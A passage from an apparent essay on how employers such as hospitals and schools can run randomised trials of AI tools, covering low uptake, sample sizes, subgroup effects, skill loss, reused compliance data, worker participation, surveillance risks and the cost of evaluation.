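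In the UCLA trial, doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of visits and saved an average of 23 seconds per note. The formula converts that to about 78 seconds per note written with the scribe. For DAX, five seconds becomes 15. The confidence intervals widen by the same factor. If the notes written with DAX would otherwise have taken about as long as the rest, its interval widens from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase, to roughly a 28% cut to an 18% increase. Adjusting for low use therefore raises the estimate but doesn't make it any more certain that the scribe saved time.

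The estimated effect also depends on who counts as a user. Roy and colleagues planned to estimate ChatGPT's effect on teachers who followed the instructions. Teachers counted if they scored at least 75% on a quiz about the guide and were among the 60% who used ChatGPT for the largest share of lessons. But a teacher just below the cutoff also used ChatGPT and may have saved time. The formula would attribute that saving to the teachers above the cutoff, so the estimate would probably be too high. Measuring use as the share of tasks in which people used the tool avoids this problem.

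Counting people instead of tasks can also exaggerate use. Lobentanzer describes a study of 332 doctors with access to Abridge. The share using it rose from 15% to 50% in eight weeks, but by the end they had written only 15% of notes with it. In the UCLA trial, roughly 15% of the doctors assigned a scribe never used it.

Low use greatly increases the number of people a trial needs. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

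n = 16 × (SD ÷ effect)²

people, where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much workers differ from one another. Suppose the nurses' average times per note have an SD of four minutes.

| Use rate | Average saving per note | Nurses needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 3 minutes | 28 |
| Two-thirds | 2 minutes | 64 |
| One-third | 1 minute | 256 |

If use of the program falls to a third, its average effect also falls to a third, and the trial needs nine times as many nurses to detect it, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. With only 200 nurses, the hospital could easily detect the effect at full use but would probably miss it at one-third use.

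Timing every nurse before the trial would reduce the number of nurses needed. If the earlier times have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, as Roy and colleagues assumed for teachers, adjusting for them cuts the number by about half, to 131 in each group. The hospital would still need a partner to reach that number. It could instead recruit only nurses who expect to use the program often, but the result would then be of little use in deciding whether to buy it for everybody. Dropping nurses who never opened the program would be worse, because those who remained would no longer be comparable with the other group.

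### Different workers, later effects and new versions

An average can hide large differences between workers. In the customer-support study, for example, new agents gained much more than experienced ones. The hospital should decide in advance which groups to report separately, such as new nurses, experienced nurses and healthcare assistants. Choosing them afterwards would make it easy to pick out a result that arose by chance. A small trial can usually only suggest who benefits most, because estimating the difference in the program's effect between two equal halves of the staff takes about four times as many people as estimating its overall effect with the same precision.

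Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, make reporting by group one of their main demands. They examined 28 cases of AI in use and argue that evaluators often rely on poor proxy measures, stop measuring too soon, or hide failures for some groups in an average. They propose evaluating an AI system by how it changes a person's ability to reach a goal, in four steps:

1. List the people affected and what each group wants to achieve.
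2. Choose measures that fit those goals.
3. Predict how the tool might help or harm people over time.
4. Measure each group for long enough to test the predictions.

The last step would be to compare people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together, and to test people without the AI after they have used it for a while. Suppose a new nurse takes five minutes to write a note with the AI and eight without it. A year later the AI fails for a day, and she takes 11 minutes, while nurses who never had it take seven. The AI saves her time while it is running but may have kept her from learning the job.

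A ten-week trial of an AI system could miss a slow loss of skill among nurses. There is some evidence that using AI can lead to such a loss. Lobentanzer describes a randomised trial in which students who had used ChatGPT as a study aid scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for the others. Nurses may forget less because they practise every day.

Mondal and Bhardwaj's focus on ability is too narrow for judging whether work has improved. Their suggested measures include the quality of decisions, safety and how well people remember what they learned. A nurse could improve on all of these and still go home more exhausted, so the hospital would also have to set goals for hours and strain.

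Measuring some outcomes also takes far more people and time than one employer has. A trial would need about 3,200 workers in each group for a year to detect a fall in yearly resignations from 10% to 8%. Several hospitals could pool their records, and Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a shared database of results for purposes like this. They also want researchers to register their study plans before deployment and follow common reporting standards, as medical researchers do for clinical trials.

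The software may change during the trial. OpenAI updated the free version of ChatGPT during Roy and colleagues' study, giving users limited access to GPT-4o. In Olson and colleagues' study, the vendor confirmed that every site had used the same version for nine months, and Consultant360 reports that the Wisconsin researchers saw no drift in the software's performance. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair after an update, because both groups are studied over the same dates, but the result then combines the effects of two versions. The hospital should record the date of every update so that it can analyse the periods separately.

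### Data collected for another purpose

Hospitals and schools already keep records on their AI tools, such as error reports, login counts and safety checks. These records are easy to reuse, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected for monitoring or compliance often can't support comparisons between systems.

Companies testing self-driving cars in California, for example, had to report each time the automated system disengaged. But one company might test on quiet streets and another in heavy traffic, so fewer disengagements don't necessarily mean a safer car. Crash counts are also hard to compare unless researchers know how far the cars drove. A study of Waymo's cars had that figure, 7.14 million miles, which makes the comparison much better, though it still depends on matching the roads and conditions.

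Suppose one ward reports ten errors in AI-drafted notes and another reports four. If the first ward produced 20,000 notes and the second 2,000, the second has four times the error rate. This comparison could still be misleading, because nurses who check more carefully will find more errors. Error rates also don't measure how long the checking took.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states what the evaluators want to claim and what evidence they need to support it. It covers the outcome, the number of opportunities for it to occur, the conditions, how the data are produced and who has access to them. They want developers to settle this before deployment, because nobody can recover records that the system never kept. The proposal is conceptual, and they acknowledge that it needs more work for uses other than self-driving cars. Hospitals also can't calculate how often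 an outcome occurs if they lack records of how many opportunities there were for it.

### Who chooses the outcomes

The nurses may care more about leaving on time, or getting fewer phone calls at home about something missing from the handover, than about minutes per note. The hospital is more likely to notice such effects if it asks nurses what matters to them before choosing its measures.

Kawakami and colleagues trace worker participation in technology design to Scandinavian projects in the late twentieth century, in which trade unionists with strong legal protections worked with Marxist computer scientists. In the United States today, workers rarely take part in developing AI, and when they do, they rarely have the power to change much. Evaluation could repeat this pattern if managers choose which outcomes to measure and then ask nurses to comment only on the survey's wording.

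Workers shouldn't choose all the outcomes that a test measures. Patients need accurate handovers, and a union that opposes the program has as much reason as the vendor to pick measures that favour its side. Registering a short list of outcomes agreed by nurses, managers and patients would make it harder for any of them to drop an inconvenient result.

Managers can use the same measurements for surveillance. A log of how long each nurse spends on a note could help a researcher estimate time savings, but it could also help a manager find the slowest nurse. If nurses fear that managers will use the log this way, they may rush their checking, and the trial will then record a time saving that the AI system did not produce.

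Individual records are therefore safer with a university or a joint committee of staff and managers. Managers could receive results for groups large enough to hide each person, and the agreement could ban using trial data to decide discipline or pay. Small studies need particular care because even group results can identify people. The nine clinicians in Singapore included only one neurologist and one surgeon, so results by specialty would have identified those two to colleagues.

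Research ethics committees don't always protect the workers being studied. Tan and Heng's hospital classed their study as quality improvement, so it didn't need formal review. Olson and colleagues' university decided that their analysis of anonymised survey data was not research on human participants. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but they mean workers' protection can depend on what their employer promises.

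Vendors often control the most detailed data. Lin and colleagues describe a conflict between access and independence, because the company that knows most about how a system is used also has an interest in the result. They would let developers take part but require them to explain their definitions and methods, with outside audits or replication where possible. Before it signs the contract, the hospital can protect itself by securing the right to export its logs and publish its findings.

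### The case against heavy evaluation

A proper trial takes staff time, and money that a hospital could spend on nurses. It also delays a tool that may help, and the vendor may have replaced the product by the time the results appear. These objections are serious, especially for a small school, or when a program is cheap and staff can stop using it at any time.

Trials can be quick. Roy and colleagues began recruiting schools on 1 February 2024, randomised them on 19 March and planned to finish data collection in July. Schools could receive up to £130 for each of the 259 teachers, or about £34,000 in total, excluding the cost of the researchers' time. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 28 minutes a week (2.3 hours over five weeks), close to the 25 minutes they found. They dropped the idea of measuring pupils' results because it would have needed at least 156 schools,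 and one term was probably too short to see a change.

Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the cost of evaluation should be weighed against the harm it prevents. This is persuasive for a sepsis alert but much less so for a quiz generator. A buyer can estimate whether a trial is worth running. If licences cost £300,000 a year and a trial has a one-in-five chance of leading the hospital to cancel them, the trial is worth about £60,000 for each year of the contract, before counting any benefit to nurses or patients.

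They also suggest using AI to simulate users, which could predict long-term effects in days. They say the strongest objection to their plan is that the simulations may share the blind spots of the system being tested, and they would check the simulations against real data. Simulating worker outcomes has a more basic problem, because a language model playing a nurse doesn't get tired or have a shift to finish. Its answers about strain would be guesses based on what real nurses have said about other tools.

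The strongest objection is that results go out of date. A finding that a 2024 model saved 25 minutes a week is weak evidence of the exact saving today. But an employer can keep testing by randomising updates as well, giving each new version to a randomly chosen half of the staff a month early. Nobody has to stop using AI for this.

Waiting for the technology to settle down can make a trial harder to run. Once nurses rely on a program, they may refuse to work without it, as some programmers did in METR's second trial. A trial is easiest to run when a hospital has too few licences, such as 100 for 200 nurses, and has to choose who gets one anyway. It can draw names at random and ask all the nurses, a few times over the next three months, what time they left work the day before.
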